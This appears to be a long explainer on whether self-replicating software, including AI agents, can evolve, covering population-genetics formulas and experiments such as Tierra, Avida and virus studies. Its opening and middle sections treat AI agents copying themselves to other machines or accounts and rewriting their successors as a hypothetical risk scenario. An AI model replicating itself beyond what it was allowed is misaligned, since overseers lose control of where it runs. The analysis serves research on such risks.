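# Evolution among self-replicating software agents: selection, fitness and speed compared with biology

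## What does it take for software to evolve?

Evolution by natural selection is a change in a population that happens because some members leave more offspring than others and the offspring resemble their parents. Charles Darwin worked out the idea for plants and animals, but it doesn't depend on cells or DNA. A program can also evolve if it copies itself and the copies sometimes differ from it in ways that they pass on. Programmers have experimented with such programs since the 1950s. The subject has recently become more practical because companies now sell AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers have begun to test whether these can act as self-replicating agents, meaning agents that can set up a working copy of themselves, or of a successor, on another machine or account. If they can, researchers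 can use evolutionary theory to predict what the copies will turn into.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Discussions of what evolution requires usually start with *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation), different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that a population will change as long as all three hold.

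He later improved the wording of the part about heredity. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects reproduction by then. Godfrey-Smith pointed out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that it is enough for the trait to pass from parent to offspring, even if the success that came with it does not. The usual short list of conditions is variation, heredity, and differences in reproduction that correlate with the variation.

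Software can qualify because the list leaves out several requirements one might expect. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through genes or culture. He did not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are already under selection if one divides faster than the other. Variation also does not have to be random. Godfrey-Smith allows for changes that tend in a useful direction, though he adds that selection may then explain less of the result.

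Lewontin described an experiment that shows how little evolution requires. Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the miscopied molecules multiplied faster than the original. With a substance in the mixture that hinders copying, the original type took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so an hour of unchecked growth would multiply the ratio of mutants to originals by roughly 40,000. Without that substance, both doubled every minute, so their proportions would stay the same. A variant's fitness therefore depends on its environment, and a change in the environment can remove its advantage.

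The three conditions do not guarantee change. In his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith imagines tall individuals who have slightly more offspring than short ones, but whose offspring are slightly shorter than themselves. The two tendencies can cancel out, leaving the population unchanged. Something similar could happen to programs that spread well but copy themselves inaccurately.

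### A virus, a genetic algorithm and a careless copier

A computer virus is machine code that inserts copies of itself into other programs. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) cited reports that the number of infected systems was roughly doubling every year. But if every copy is identical, the population has no variation for selection to act on, so the virus becomes more common without evolving.

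Some viruses of that period, called polymorphic viruses, did change from copy to copy. They disguised their own code, in some cases with a new random encryption key for each infection, so that antivirus scanners could not recognise them by a fixed pattern. Spafford did not count this as evolution, because the structure of the code changed but its function did not. Heredity is also missing, at least when the key is random, because a copy that happens to get a key that helps it survive does not pass that key on.

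Viruses that people keep rewriting are a harder case. Spafford knew of more than a dozen variants of some IBM PC viruses, most of them apparently written by programmers who wanted to avoid detection or do a different kind of damage. He denied that this was evolution either, because every change came from outside the virus. That looks too strict by Lewontin's list, since a family of viruses whose members differ, copy faithfully and spread at different rates meets all three conditions, whoever wrote the differences. But such a family can't produce new variants on its own. If the programmers stop, the best existing variant spreads and then the family stops changing. AI agents can write code, so they might do the rewriting themselves.

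A genetic algorithm is a search method modeled on breeding. The computer starts with a population of candidate solutions to a problem, such as school timetables, scores each one, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats. The population evolves because it has variation, heredity and unequal reproduction. But the candidates are data and don't copy themselves. The experimenter's program copies them by a rule the experimenter wrote.

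The biologist Thomas Ray argued in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that organisms in a genetic algorithm are not free to evolve their own ways of succeeding, and that selection by a preset rule can never be as creative as natural selection. "Never" may be too strong, and Ray had a rival system of his own to defend, but he had identified a real difference. The International Society for Artificial Life tests for it by asking whether a mutation could leave the organism unable to replicate. In a genetic algorithm no mutation can do that, because the copying machinery is outside the organism.

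When a program carries its own copying instructions and sometimes makes mistakes in following them, a mutation can improve or ruin its ability to copy itself. The three conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and differences in reproductive success) may then hold without anyone choosing which programs reproduce. Ray's Tierra and the later Avida are systems of this kind.

Evolving software is hard because almost any random change to ordinary machine code produces a program that does not run. Ray called such code brittle because virtually none of the possible programs work. Mutation produces plenty of variation, but the altered copies crash before they can reproduce. Ray therefore designed a machine language in which programs can survive more of these errors.

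### Fitness and fitness functions

In biology, a variant's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves, relative to others in the same environment. "Expected" means a statistical average, so an organism with an even chance of leaving no offspring or ten has an expected number of five. Some biologists use only realized fitness, the number of offspring an organism actually leaves, and this makes little difference in practice. Expected fitness is more useful for prediction because it distinguishes a lasting advantage from luck.

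The timing of reproduction matters as well as the number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that both split into two, one after a day and the other after two days. After ten days, one founder of the fast type has 1,024 descendants and one founder of the slow type has 32. Because programs can take minutes or weeks to copy themselves, reproduction speed is likely to be one of the larger differences between variants.

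A fitness function, by contrast, is a score that a person chooses or builds into a system, and that determines which variants the system copies. The school timetables have a fitness function, but bacteria don't. The International Society for Artificial Life makes the same distinction between explicit and implicit fitness, and compares the explicit kind to breeding dogs for the colour of their fur. A program with high fitness need only be good at ending up with many copies, though the shared word can make it sound as if the program must be good at something else.

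Natural and artificial selection differ in whether someone chooses which individuals reproduce. Darwin modelled natural selection on the work of breeders, who decide which pigeons or cattle reproduce. In nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry, the struggle for existence has a comparable effect. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction unimportant for biological theory, because preference and choice play a causal part in many cases of natural selection, with or without humans, and a pigeon fancier is part of the pigeon's environment. He seems right, at least about the mechanism.

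Predicting what will evolve, however, depends heavily on knowing who or what does the selecting. Under a fitness function, a population moves toward whatever the score rewards, and the person who set the score can change it. Without one, the population moves toward whatever leaves copies, and there is no score to change. Much software falls between these two cases. People who install one agent and delete another affect which agents become common, even though they do not intend to breed them.

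### What an AI agent could pass on

An AI agent has two main parts, the weights and the scaffold. The weights are a file of numbers, often many billions of them, that holds what a trained AI model has learned. The scaffold is the code, instructions and memory files that turn the model into an agent. The code passes the model's output to other programs, the instructions set its task, and the memory files keep notes from one session to the next. Both parts are ordinary data, which a computer can copy without error, so either could serve as the inherited material. Changing the weights usefully takes further training or a switch to another model. Changing the scaffold can be as simple as editing a paragraph of text, and an agent will usually still work if its instructions contain a misspelt word, so the scaffold is probably far less brittle than Ray's machine code. A copy can also inherit its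 parent's memory files and start out with everything its parent wrote down, which most animals cannot do. Many agents reach their model over a network, from a company's servers. If such an agent copies itself, it copies only the scaffold, and the company can replace the model used by the whole lineage at once.

Richard Dawkins called anything that gets copied a replicator. The essay *Darwin's LLMs* notes that this includes every digital file, so calling something a replicator tells us little about whether it will evolve. The replicators that matter for evolution are those whose features affect how often they are copied, whether they do the copying or something else does. David Hull added the term "interactor", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* entry defines as the entity that interacts as a whole with its environment and so causes some replicators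 to be copied more than others. For an AI agent, the stored files are most naturally seen as the replicators and the running agent as the interactor. If an administrator shuts down a running agent because of what it does, its files lose a chance to spread. Godfrey-Smith warns against relying too heavily on these terms, since evolution requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. This looser requirement is useful for AI agents, because one that rewrites half its scaffold in its successor has not strictly copied itself.

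### From von Neumann to Core War

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how machines could produce machines more complicated than themselves. He set aside cases like crystals, which also grow more of themselves. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, quotes his requirement that such machines have "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations" as well as the ability to reproduce. His design had a tape carrying a coded description, a unit that builds whatever the tape describes, a unit that copies the tape without interpreting it, and a controller that coordinates them. When the tape describes the machine itself, the machine builds a second machine and gives it a copy of the tape.

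Using the tape twice, once as instructions and once as data, avoids an endless regress in which the description would have to contain a description of itself. It also makes heredity possible, because a change to the tape appears in both the offspring and its tape. The files of an AI agent have the same double use, because a computer runs them to produce behaviour and copies them as data. Von Neumann worked out one version in detail, on a grid where a single machine and its tape took up about 200,000 cells, far too many for the computers of the day. After he died in 1957, Arthur Burks completed and edited the work, which appeared as von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). The first implementation, somewhat simplified, came in 1995.

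Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group at Princeton, had evolution running on a computer by 1953. He started on graph paper, with a strip of squares, some of which held a whole number. At each step a number copied itself as many squares to the left or right as its own value. If two numbers landed on the same square, a different number took that square, which served as a mutation. The strip settled into a stable state, and Barricelli wrote with disappointment that the numbers "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Clusters formed that reproduced as groups, and parasites appeared among them. In his experiments, reproduction with heritable mutation was enough for change, but complexity arose only when numbers could reproduce only with each other's help.

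Programming games came next, and at first people made most of the improvements. Bell Labs' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* (1971) preserves the rules and a letter from the inventors. Victor Vyssotsky proposed the game in August 1961, and Doug McIlroy wrote the umpire program that night. Each player wrote a species of program for an IBM 7090 computer. The programs took turns in a shared stretch of memory, usually 10,000 locations, where they searched for rivals, destroyed them and copied themselves into free space. The flyer advertised survival "and (hopefully) evolution". The programs evolved chiefly through their players, who could study all the programs after each game and rewrite their own for the next.

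The one exception was a species written by Robert Morris, 44 memory cells long, that attacked by striking a certain distance into its neighbour. The program kept that distance for its next target if the strike worked and changed it if the strike failed. New copies started with a distance that had already worked. A single number therefore varied within the species, passed to offspring and affected how well they did, which comes close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. The programs acquired this variation by trial, which is closer to learning than to random mutation. Nobody found a way to counter Morris's program, and it ended the game.

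A. K. Dewdney described an updated version, Core War, in *Scientific American* in May 1984. According to *CORE WARS/COREWARS*, its players write programs that try to destroy one another by overwriting memory in a real or simulated machine. Ray grouped Core War programs with viruses and worms (programs that travel between computers on their own) as capable of self-replication "but fortunately, not evolution".

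Whether software evolves is a separate question from whether it does harm. The Internet Worm of November 1988 clogged machines across the network without evolving. The programs in Thomas Ray's Tierra evolved but could harm nobody, because they ran only on a simulated computer. Ray chose this partly because he feared that code evolving on real machines would keep changing and be hard to eradicate. Software can also evolve without copying itself, as the candidates in a genetic algorithm do. For AI agents, then, three questions need separate evidence: whether the agents can copy themselves; whether the copies differ, pass on their differences and multiply at different rates because of them; and whether the result does any harm.

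## How do biologists calculate what selection will do?

Lewontin's conditions determine only whether a population can evolve. To calculate how fast it will change and which types will remain, biologists use a small set of formulas, most of them developed between 1930 and the 1980s. The inputs are how common each type is, how many copies it leaves and how often the copies differ from their parent. The formulas apply to programs as well as to bacteria, as long as their assumptions hold.

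### The Price equation

In the early 1970s, George Price found a formula for how much the average of any trait changes over one generation. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) derives a version for populations with separate generations.

Suppose that type i makes up a share pᵢ of the population, has a trait value zᵢ and leaves fᵢ copies on average. Write F for the mean fitness and Z for the mean trait value. In the next generation, the fraction of individuals with a parent of type i is pᵢfᵢ/F, because types that leave more copies take up more of the total. If those offspring have an average trait value of zᵢ′, the new mean Z′ is the sum of pᵢfᵢzᵢ′/F over all types. Now split zᵢ′ into the parent's value zᵢ and the difference (zᵢ′ − zᵢ), and subtract the old mean:

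Z′ − Z = Cov(f, z)/F + Σ pᵢfᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)/F

Cov(f, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait, which is positive when types with a higher trait value leave more copies. The first term on the right is the selection term. The second is the transmission term, the average difference between offspring and their parents, weighted by how many offspring each parent has. Harris calls it the mutation term because offspring in his model differ from their parents only through mutation.

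To put numbers on Godfrey-Smith's example of tall parents with slightly shorter children, suppose half the population is 180 cm tall and leaves 1.2 offspring each, while the other half is 170 cm tall and leaves 1.0. The covariance between height and fitness is 0.5 and the mean fitness is 1.1, so selection raises the average height by 0.45 cm. If the children of tall parents are on average 0.83 cm shorter than their parents, the transmission term is −0.45 cm and the average height does not change.

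The Price equation needs almost no assumptions because it follows from the definition of an average. It does assume that every member of the new generation has a parent in the old one, so an agent that a company writes from scratch would require an extra term. The equation also covers only one generation. Extending it to the next requires that generation's fitnesses and parent-offspring differences, which the equation doesn't supply.

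### Fisher's theorem

Fitness is itself a trait, so it can take the place of z. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, the transmission term is zero and what remains is

rise in mean fitness = variance in fitness / mean fitness

This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance can't be negative, so mean fitness never falls if there is no mutation.

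If half the population has fitness 1.0 and half has 1.2, the mean is 1.1 and every individual is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.01. Mean fitness therefore rises by 0.01/1.1, or about 0.009, in one generation. Counting the offspring directly gives the same answer, since the fitter type's share goes from 50% to 54.5% and the mean from 1.100 to 1.109. After ten generations the fitter type makes up 86% of the population, and the rise per generation has fallen to about 0.004. Selection reduces the variation it acts on, and the mean can't pass 1.2 unless a fitter type appears.

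Mutation can cancel the rise. Suppose one in twelve offspring of the fitter type mutates to the slower type. A fitter parent then leaves 1.1 offspring of its own type, which equals the population's mean, so the population stays half and half indefinitely. Biologists call this a mutation-selection balance. In nature, most mutations that affect fitness lower it, so the transmission term usually counteracts the selection term.

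Fisher's theorem also requires each type's fitness to stay the same from one generation to the next. Biologists have long argued over what Fisher meant. On a common modern reading, which is narrower than the formula above, the variance measures only the part of the change in average fitness that selection causes by altering how common each gene is. A worsening environment can outweigh that part.

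### The error threshold

If the mutation rate in the example doubles, so that one in six of the fitter type's offspring is slow, a fitter parent leaves 1.2 × 5/6 = 1.0 offspring of its own type, the same as a slow parent. The fitter type's share at balance falls from a half to zero. In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) call the number of same-type offspring per parent the replacement rate, and show that a type with higher fitness disappears once its replacement rate drops below that of a competitor.

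Manfred Eigen reached this result in 1971 while studying long sequences such as RNA molecules. In his simplest case one sequence, the master, copies itself σ times as fast as all the others. It has L sites, and each site has a chance u of a copying error. All L sites come out right with probability (1 − u)^L, so the master persists only if

(1 − u)^L > 1/σ

A master sequence with 1,000 sites that copies itself twice as fast as its mutants persists only if u, the error rate per site, stays below about 0.0007, or 0.7 errors per copy. This limit depends more on the master's length than on its copying advantage. Doubling the number of sites halves the limit, whereas increasing the advantage from twofold to tenfold raises it only from 0.0007 to 0.0023.

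Eigen's result creates a puzzle about the origin of life. The first self-copying molecules presumably copied themselves inaccurately, so they could not have been long enough to encode the machinery for more accurate copying.

Organisms differ widely in how accurately they copy their genomes. *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes* (Jain and Krug, 2006) lists about 6.5 mutations per genome for Qβ, an RNA virus that infects bacteria, and 0.0025 for the bacterium *E. coli*, whose genome is a thousand times longer. At 6.5 errors per copy, about one copy in 650 would have no errors. If every error were harmful, the master sequence of Qβ would have to be more than 650 times as fit as its mutants to persist.

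Many errors must therefore do little harm. Schuster and Fontana, in *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, found that large networks of different RNA sequences fold into the same shape. The population has to preserve the shape rather than the exact sequence, so it can tolerate more errors when more sequences produce that shape. An agent's written instructions can also tolerate some changes, so the number of characters that must be copied correctly may be far smaller than the total. The error threshold is unlikely to limit plain file copying, which is almost free of errors, but it could matter for agents that rewrite their successors if the rewriting often breaks something that worked.

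A population can cross the error threshold without going extinct. Bull and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on relative replacement rates, while a population dies out when even its best type leaves fewer than one surviving offspring of its own type. In the worked example, the slow type persists at a replacement rate of 1.0 after the fitter one has gone.

The threshold isn't always sharp either. *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) includes a case in which each site contributes separately to fitness and the population changes gradually as the error rate rises. Eigen's formula also leaves out back mutation, in which a mutant's offspring recovers the master sequence. According to Bull and colleagues, the master sequence never vanishes completely if there is any back mutation, though the result looks much the same when back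 mutation is rare.

A finite population can lose the master by chance even when the error rate is below the threshold. *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines* (2011) notes that the expected time until this happens grows by several orders of magnitude once the error rate drops below the threshold.

### Survival of the flattest

Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection*, argue that mutation does not overpower selection beyond the error threshold. Selection still operates there, but it favours the mutants over the master sequence because errors harm them less. In Eigen's simplest case, a mutated copy of a mutant is just another mutant, so the mutants as a group lose nothing to further errors, while the master loses most of its offspring to them.

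The same trade-off can decide a contest between two unrelated types. Suppose one type leaves 10 offspring per parent and mutation leaves 30% of them intact, while another leaves 5 and 80% stay intact. The first then has 3 intact offspring per parent and the second has 4. Starting from equal numbers, the second type outnumbers the first by about 18 to 1 after ten generations, although it reproduces half as fast. If a lower mutation rate leaves 95% and 99% of the offspring intact, the faster type wins instead, with 9.5 intact offspring per parent against 4.95.

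*Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives the general rule for the case where mutations are either harmless or fatal. Selection favors the type with the highest replication speed multiplied by the fraction of its offspring that remain viable. If this fraction declines exponentially as the mutation rate rises, as the paper assumes, the advantage would pass from one of the two types above to the other at roughly 70% of the higher mutation rate, where each leaves about 4.3 intact offspring.

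The name "survival of the flattest" comes from what biologists call a fitness landscape. Each point on the ground is a possible genotype, similar genotypes lie close together, and height represents fitness. A fast but fragile type sits on a tall, narrow peak, and most of its mutants are lower down its sides. A slower, robust type sits on a low, broad hill, where a mutant is still near the top.

Harris calculates how much growth a population loses when the peak is smooth and mutations spread offspring around their parents in a bell-shaped curve. The loss depends on the size of the mutations relative to the width of the peak, and on the number of independent directions in which a genotype can vary. With ten directions and mutations a tenth as wide as the peak, the population grows at about 61% of the rate at the summit. If the mutations are as wide as the peak, it grows at less than 1% of that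 rate. A design with many parts that all have to fit together would be at a disadvantage if its copies often changed at random.

### Testing the idea in Avida

Wilke, Adami and colleagues tested this in 2001 with Avida, a system in which programs copy themselves with random errors inside a simulated computer. They let each of 40 strains evolve for 1,000 generations in two environments that differed only in mutation rate. The rate averaged 0.5 mutations per genome each time a program was copied in one environment and 2 in the other.

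The programs from the low-mutation environment tended to replicate faster. The researchers chose the 12 pairs with the largest difference in replication speed. In all 12 the low-mutation program was at least 50% faster than its partner, and in two it was more than ten times faster. They put equal numbers of each program into a population of 3,600 and repeated the competition at different mutation rates. In every pair the faster program won at low mutation rates and died out at high ones.

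The team picked pairs in which the robust program had the largest speed disadvantage, which makes the reversal more impressive than it would have been between near equals. But 12 pairs chosen from 40 don't show how often a high mutation rate produces a robust program. No one knew what made the programs robust, though Wilke and Adami suspected that redundancy and the loss of highly optimized functions contributed.

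Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions with the same 12 pairs, in populations of 250 to 10,000. They confirmed that slower programs can win at high mutation rates, but found the crossing point less stable than it had seemed. The original team had reused one random set of starting priorities for all the competitions between a given pair. These priorities determine which programs get processor time first. When Comas and colleagues drew new priorities for each run, the average crossing point at the original population size rose from about 1.4 mutations per genome to about 2.0. For one pair it fell from 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern.

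They concluded that the effect might never occur in natural viruses, whose mutation rates they put at about one per genome or lower. Their runs also showed no consistent effect of population size, whereas *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* reports one. The direction of the Avida result seems secure, but the mutation rate at which the reversal happens cannot be carried over to other systems.

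*Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* later reported a similar result in neural networks that copy themselves. Over time, the proportion of mutations that were lethal fell, while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. This fits the theory, but a shift within one kind of population is weaker evidence than a reversal in direct competition.

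### Testing it in viruses

An early biological test used viroids, small infectious RNA molecules that cause disease in plants. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes how researchers infected plants with two species, one that multiplied quickly but was easily damaged by mutation and one that multiplied more slowly but tolerated mutation better. The fast species did better under ordinary conditions, but the robust one did better when the researchers exposed the plants to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations in viroids.

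In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* (2007), Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues ran a more thorough test with vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus that grows easily in laboratory cells. They started two populations, A and B, each from a single virus with a different history, and let both adapt to the same conditions for about 100 generations. Then they estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each. Population A contained the fittest clones, but also a long tail of poor ones. Population B's clones clustered around the middle, with about a ninth of A's variance in fitness.

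In ordinary competition, A won. The researchers then added 5-fluorouracil, a chemical that causes mutations, and B did steadily better as the dose rose, overtaking A at about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second mutagen also helped B. In computer simulations based on the measured fitness of individual clones, A won every time, so individual replication speed could not explain why B prevailed.

The argument would be circular without independent evidence that B was more robust than A. Sanjuán and colleagues grew 24 lines from each population for about 25 generations, keeping the lines so small that selection could hardly remove harmful mutations. A's lines lost more fitness. The estimated rates of harmful mutation did not differ significantly between A and B, but the average harmful mutation reduced A's fitness seven times as much as B's. The team also sequenced viruses after treatment to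 check whether B had kept the mutagen out. B carried more mutations than A, which counts against that explanation.

This is the best direct evidence that the effect occurs outside a computer. However, it compares only two populations, which differed at 54 positions in their genomes, and the reversal required an artificially raised mutation rate. The experiment shows that real viruses can exhibit the effect, which had been disputed, but not how often they do so in nature.

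### When fitness depends on what others do

So far, each type has had a fixed fitness, regardless of its neighbours. Wilke and Adami call this a gap in the theory and mention a puzzling case in which one strain of vesicular stomatitis virus took over when it started as a tenth of the population, but not when it started as a thousandth. Chance or mutation could explain the difference, but so could frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's fitness changes with how common it is.

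The standard tool for such cases is the replicator equation. If xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ(x) its growth rate given the current mix, and F(x) the average growth rate of the population, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ(x) − F(x))

In the replicator equation, a type becomes more common when its fitness is above the population average and less common when it is below. The equation assumes exact copying, a very large population and random encounters between its members. It cannot produce new types, because a type that starts with a zero share of the population stays at zero.

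In a simple model, programs share a computer and meet in pairs. Restrained programs leave some memory free for others, while greedy ones take all they can. A restrained program grows at rate 3 when it meets another restrained one and at 1 when it meets a greedy one. A greedy program grows at 4 when it meets a restrained one and at 2 when it meets another greedy one. If x is the greedy share of the population, restrained programs grow at 3 − 2x on average and greedy ones at 4 − 2x. Selection always favours the greedy programs because they grow faster by 1 whatever the value of x. As they spread, both types grow more slowly, and the average growth rate of the population, 3 − x, falls from 3 towards 2. Starting from 1% of the population, the greedy type reaches half after about 4.6 units of time and 99% after about 9.2.

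The narrower reading of Fisher's theorem explains how this can happen. When the two types are equally common, the variance in growth rate is 0.25, and selection alone would raise the average at that rate. But the spread of greedy programs also worsens the surroundings of every program, which lowers the average at a rate of 0.5, so overall the average falls at a rate of 0.25. In the terms of the Price equation, the copies have lower fitness than their parents despite having identical code, because more of their neighbours are greedy.

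If each type does better when it is rare, both persist. If each does better when it is common, the one that starts out common enough takes over. This would fit the virus that won when it started as a tenth of the population but not when it started as a thousandth. So when agents compete for the same machines or customers, a variant's performance on its own may not be enough to predict whether it will spread.

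### What the long-run predictions assume

The Price equation covers a single generation, whereas the error threshold and survival of the flattest predict where a population ends up. To make both predictions, biologists list the types and record, for every pair, how many offspring of one type a parent of the other leaves. In the example where one in twelve offspring mutates, a fast parent leaves 1.1 fast and 0.1 slow offspring, and a slow parent leaves 1.0 slow ones. These numbers form a matrix, and repeatedly multiplying the counts of each type by it gives the counts in each later generation. From any start that includes the fast type, the mix approaches half fast and half slow, and growth approaches a factor of 1.1 per generation. That factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the final mix is the corresponding eigenvector. At the error threshold, a different type's factor becomes the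 largest.

This works only if the matrix stays the same. The list of types must be finite, and their fitness and mutation rates must be constant. Jain and Krug add that the usual models assume asexual reproduction and a population larger than the number of possible genotypes. They concede that the second assumption is often unrealistic. A genome with four possible letters at each of 1,000 sites already has more possible sequences than there are atoms in the universe. The assumption can still be reasonable if the population stays close to one fitness peak.

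Luck matters most when a type is new. Suppose each copy of a variant leaves 1.2 copies on average, with the number varying at random according to a Poisson distribution. A lineage that starts from a single copy then has about a 69% chance of dying out, even though it would grow by 20% per generation under the formulas for infinite populations. A few self-replicating agents could easily disappear in this way, even with a reproductive advantage.

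Asexual reproduction may not describe agents well either, if they can take useful code from unrelated agents. A company that changes its security or its prices also changes the fitness of every agent on its servers.

These models also assume that mutations occur regardless of whether they help. Survival of the flattest depends on random changes that push offspring away from a good design, and Harris's smooth-peak calculation treats a change and its reverse as equally likely. An agent that rewrites its successor would choose changes it expects to help, and later generations might never return to an earlier design. Harris argues that we should not then expect a steady state of the biological kind, and he replaces the fixed list of types with an endlessly branching tree of programs.

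## What happened when self-replicating programs were left to evolve?

The formulas of population genetics can predict how a population will change if its types and their fitness are already known, but they can't predict which new types will appear. To find out, researchers since about 1990 have let self-copying programs run inside simulated computers and recorded what evolved.

### Tierra: space, energy and a reaper

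Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built a simulated computer called Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he compared its memory to living space and its processor time to the energy that organisms get from the sun. The memory held 60,000 instructions. Only the program that occupied a block of memory could write to it, but any program could read or run the code there. The programs took turns on the processor. Once they filled 80% of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back and moved forward when they made errors, so old and faulty programs tended to be deleted first. Tierra also flipped bits at random, and about one in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions was copied incorrectly.

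Ray started each run with a single 80-instruction program that he had written to test the system. The program only copied itself. It found the markers at its beginning and end, calculated its length from their positions, claimed a free block of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. About 375 descendants filled the memory after the system had executed about 400,000 instructions.

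Programs of only 45 instructions usually appeared within the first few million instructions executed. A single mutation can produce them. Instruction 42 of the ancestor is part of the marker in front of its copying routine, and flipping one bit turns that marker into the one for the end of the program. The mutant then measures itself as 45 instructions long and leaves offspring that lack a copying routine. These offspring cannot reproduce alone, but Tierran programs find their routines by searching nearby memory for the right marker, including their neighbours' code. A 45-instruction program next to a complete one therefore runs its neighbour's copying routine and reproduces.

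Ray called these programs parasites. They harmed their hosts only by competing with them, but they competed well where the rules favoured short programs. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, so they made errors and the reaper removed them. The host and parasite populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey.

Some 79-instruction programs were resistant to parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, its descendants soon died out. Programs of 79 instructions dominated some runs for long periods, though occasionally a 51-instruction parasite overcame their resistance. Ray tested 15 variants of that length against a resistant host, and only one could invade.

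Other hosts evolved to exploit the parasites. One 80-instruction program differed from the ancestor by 19 instructions. When a parasite ran this program's copying routine, the routine kept control and loaded the parasite's processor with the host's location and length, so the processor made copies of the host from then on. Ray called such programs hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites extinct. That left a community of close relatives, in which programs of 61 instructions evolved. These could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back. They seem to have had an advantage because they were shorter. Then programs of 27 instructions appeared that sat between two of these and captured control as it passed.

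Parasites could also preserve variety. Ray let 20 hosts of different lengths compete, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest survived. When he added the 45-instruction parasite, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after a slightly longer run. He reported only one comparison, so chance may have contributed.

Ray had programmed none of these relationships, but he had chosen how processor time depended on a program's length, and that choice had large effects. If every program got the same amount of time, short programs had the advantage and parasites flourished. If long programs got more than their proportional share, programs grew, usually to several hundred instructions and once to more than 23,000. If time was exactly proportional to length, programs stayed around 80 instructions long while the system executed between 178 million and 1.44 billion instructions,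 then grew to between 400 and 800 within another one or two million.

Two communities died out soon after the typical length of their programs rose from about 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged, so a program of 1,000 instructions made between 0.4 and 1 copying errors per offspring, compared with less than 0.1 for the ancestor. He suspected that hardly any program could still copy itself accurately. In one of the two communities, the last programs able to reproduce produced only sterile offspring. This was true extinction, which Bull and colleagues distinguish from crossing the error threshold.

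### Avida: processor time for solving problems

In Tierra, a program could gain only by copying itself more efficiently or by exploiting other programs. In Avida, programs can also gain by performing tasks. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test Darwin's idea that organs as complicated as the eye evolve through many intermediate stages, sometimes changing function along the way.

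An Avida program can read strings of 32 binary digits and output a new one. If every digit of the output matches the correct answer for one of nine logic functions, the program receives more processor time and so copies itself sooner. Each of the two simplest functions doubles its share. The hardest, EQU, compares two strings and writes a 1 wherever they agree, and it multiplies the share by 32. Each function counts once, and the rewards multiply, so a program that performs all nine gets about 33 million times as much processor time as a program of the same length that performs none. Avida combines natural selection with a fitness function, because the researchers decide which tasks are rewarded but the program still has to make its own copies.

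Only one of the 26 available instructions, "not and", performs logic. Computing EQU requires using it at least five times, correctly arranged with other instructions. The shortest EQU program the researchers wrote had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

The experiment started with 50 populations, each with 3,600 identical programs. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 were blank filler. It performed none of the nine functions. Each run lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations, and by the end 23 of the 50 populations had evolved EQU.

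In another 50 populations only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it, although they produced more variants on average than the earlier populations (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The researchers also ran 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler functions earned nothing. Of these, 124 evolved EQU, including at least one for each combination of unrewarded functions. The populations therefore needed some useful intermediate steps to evolve EQU, but no particular step was essential.

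Lenski and colleagues reconstructed one successful lineage mutation by mutation. The EQU function appeared at the 111th step that changed the program. A single altered instruction completed it, but by then the function depended on 35 of the program's 60 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. Of the 111 steps, 45 had raised fitness, 48 had made no difference and 18 had lowered it, two of them by more than half.

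One of those two mutations came immediately before EQU appeared and destroyed the program's ability to perform a simple function. To test whether it had preceded EQU only by chance, the researchers reversed it in the first program that performed EQU, and the program lost EQU. In five of the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it. Selection would normally eliminate a program with such a mutation, but the program can survive long enough to produce one unusual descendant.

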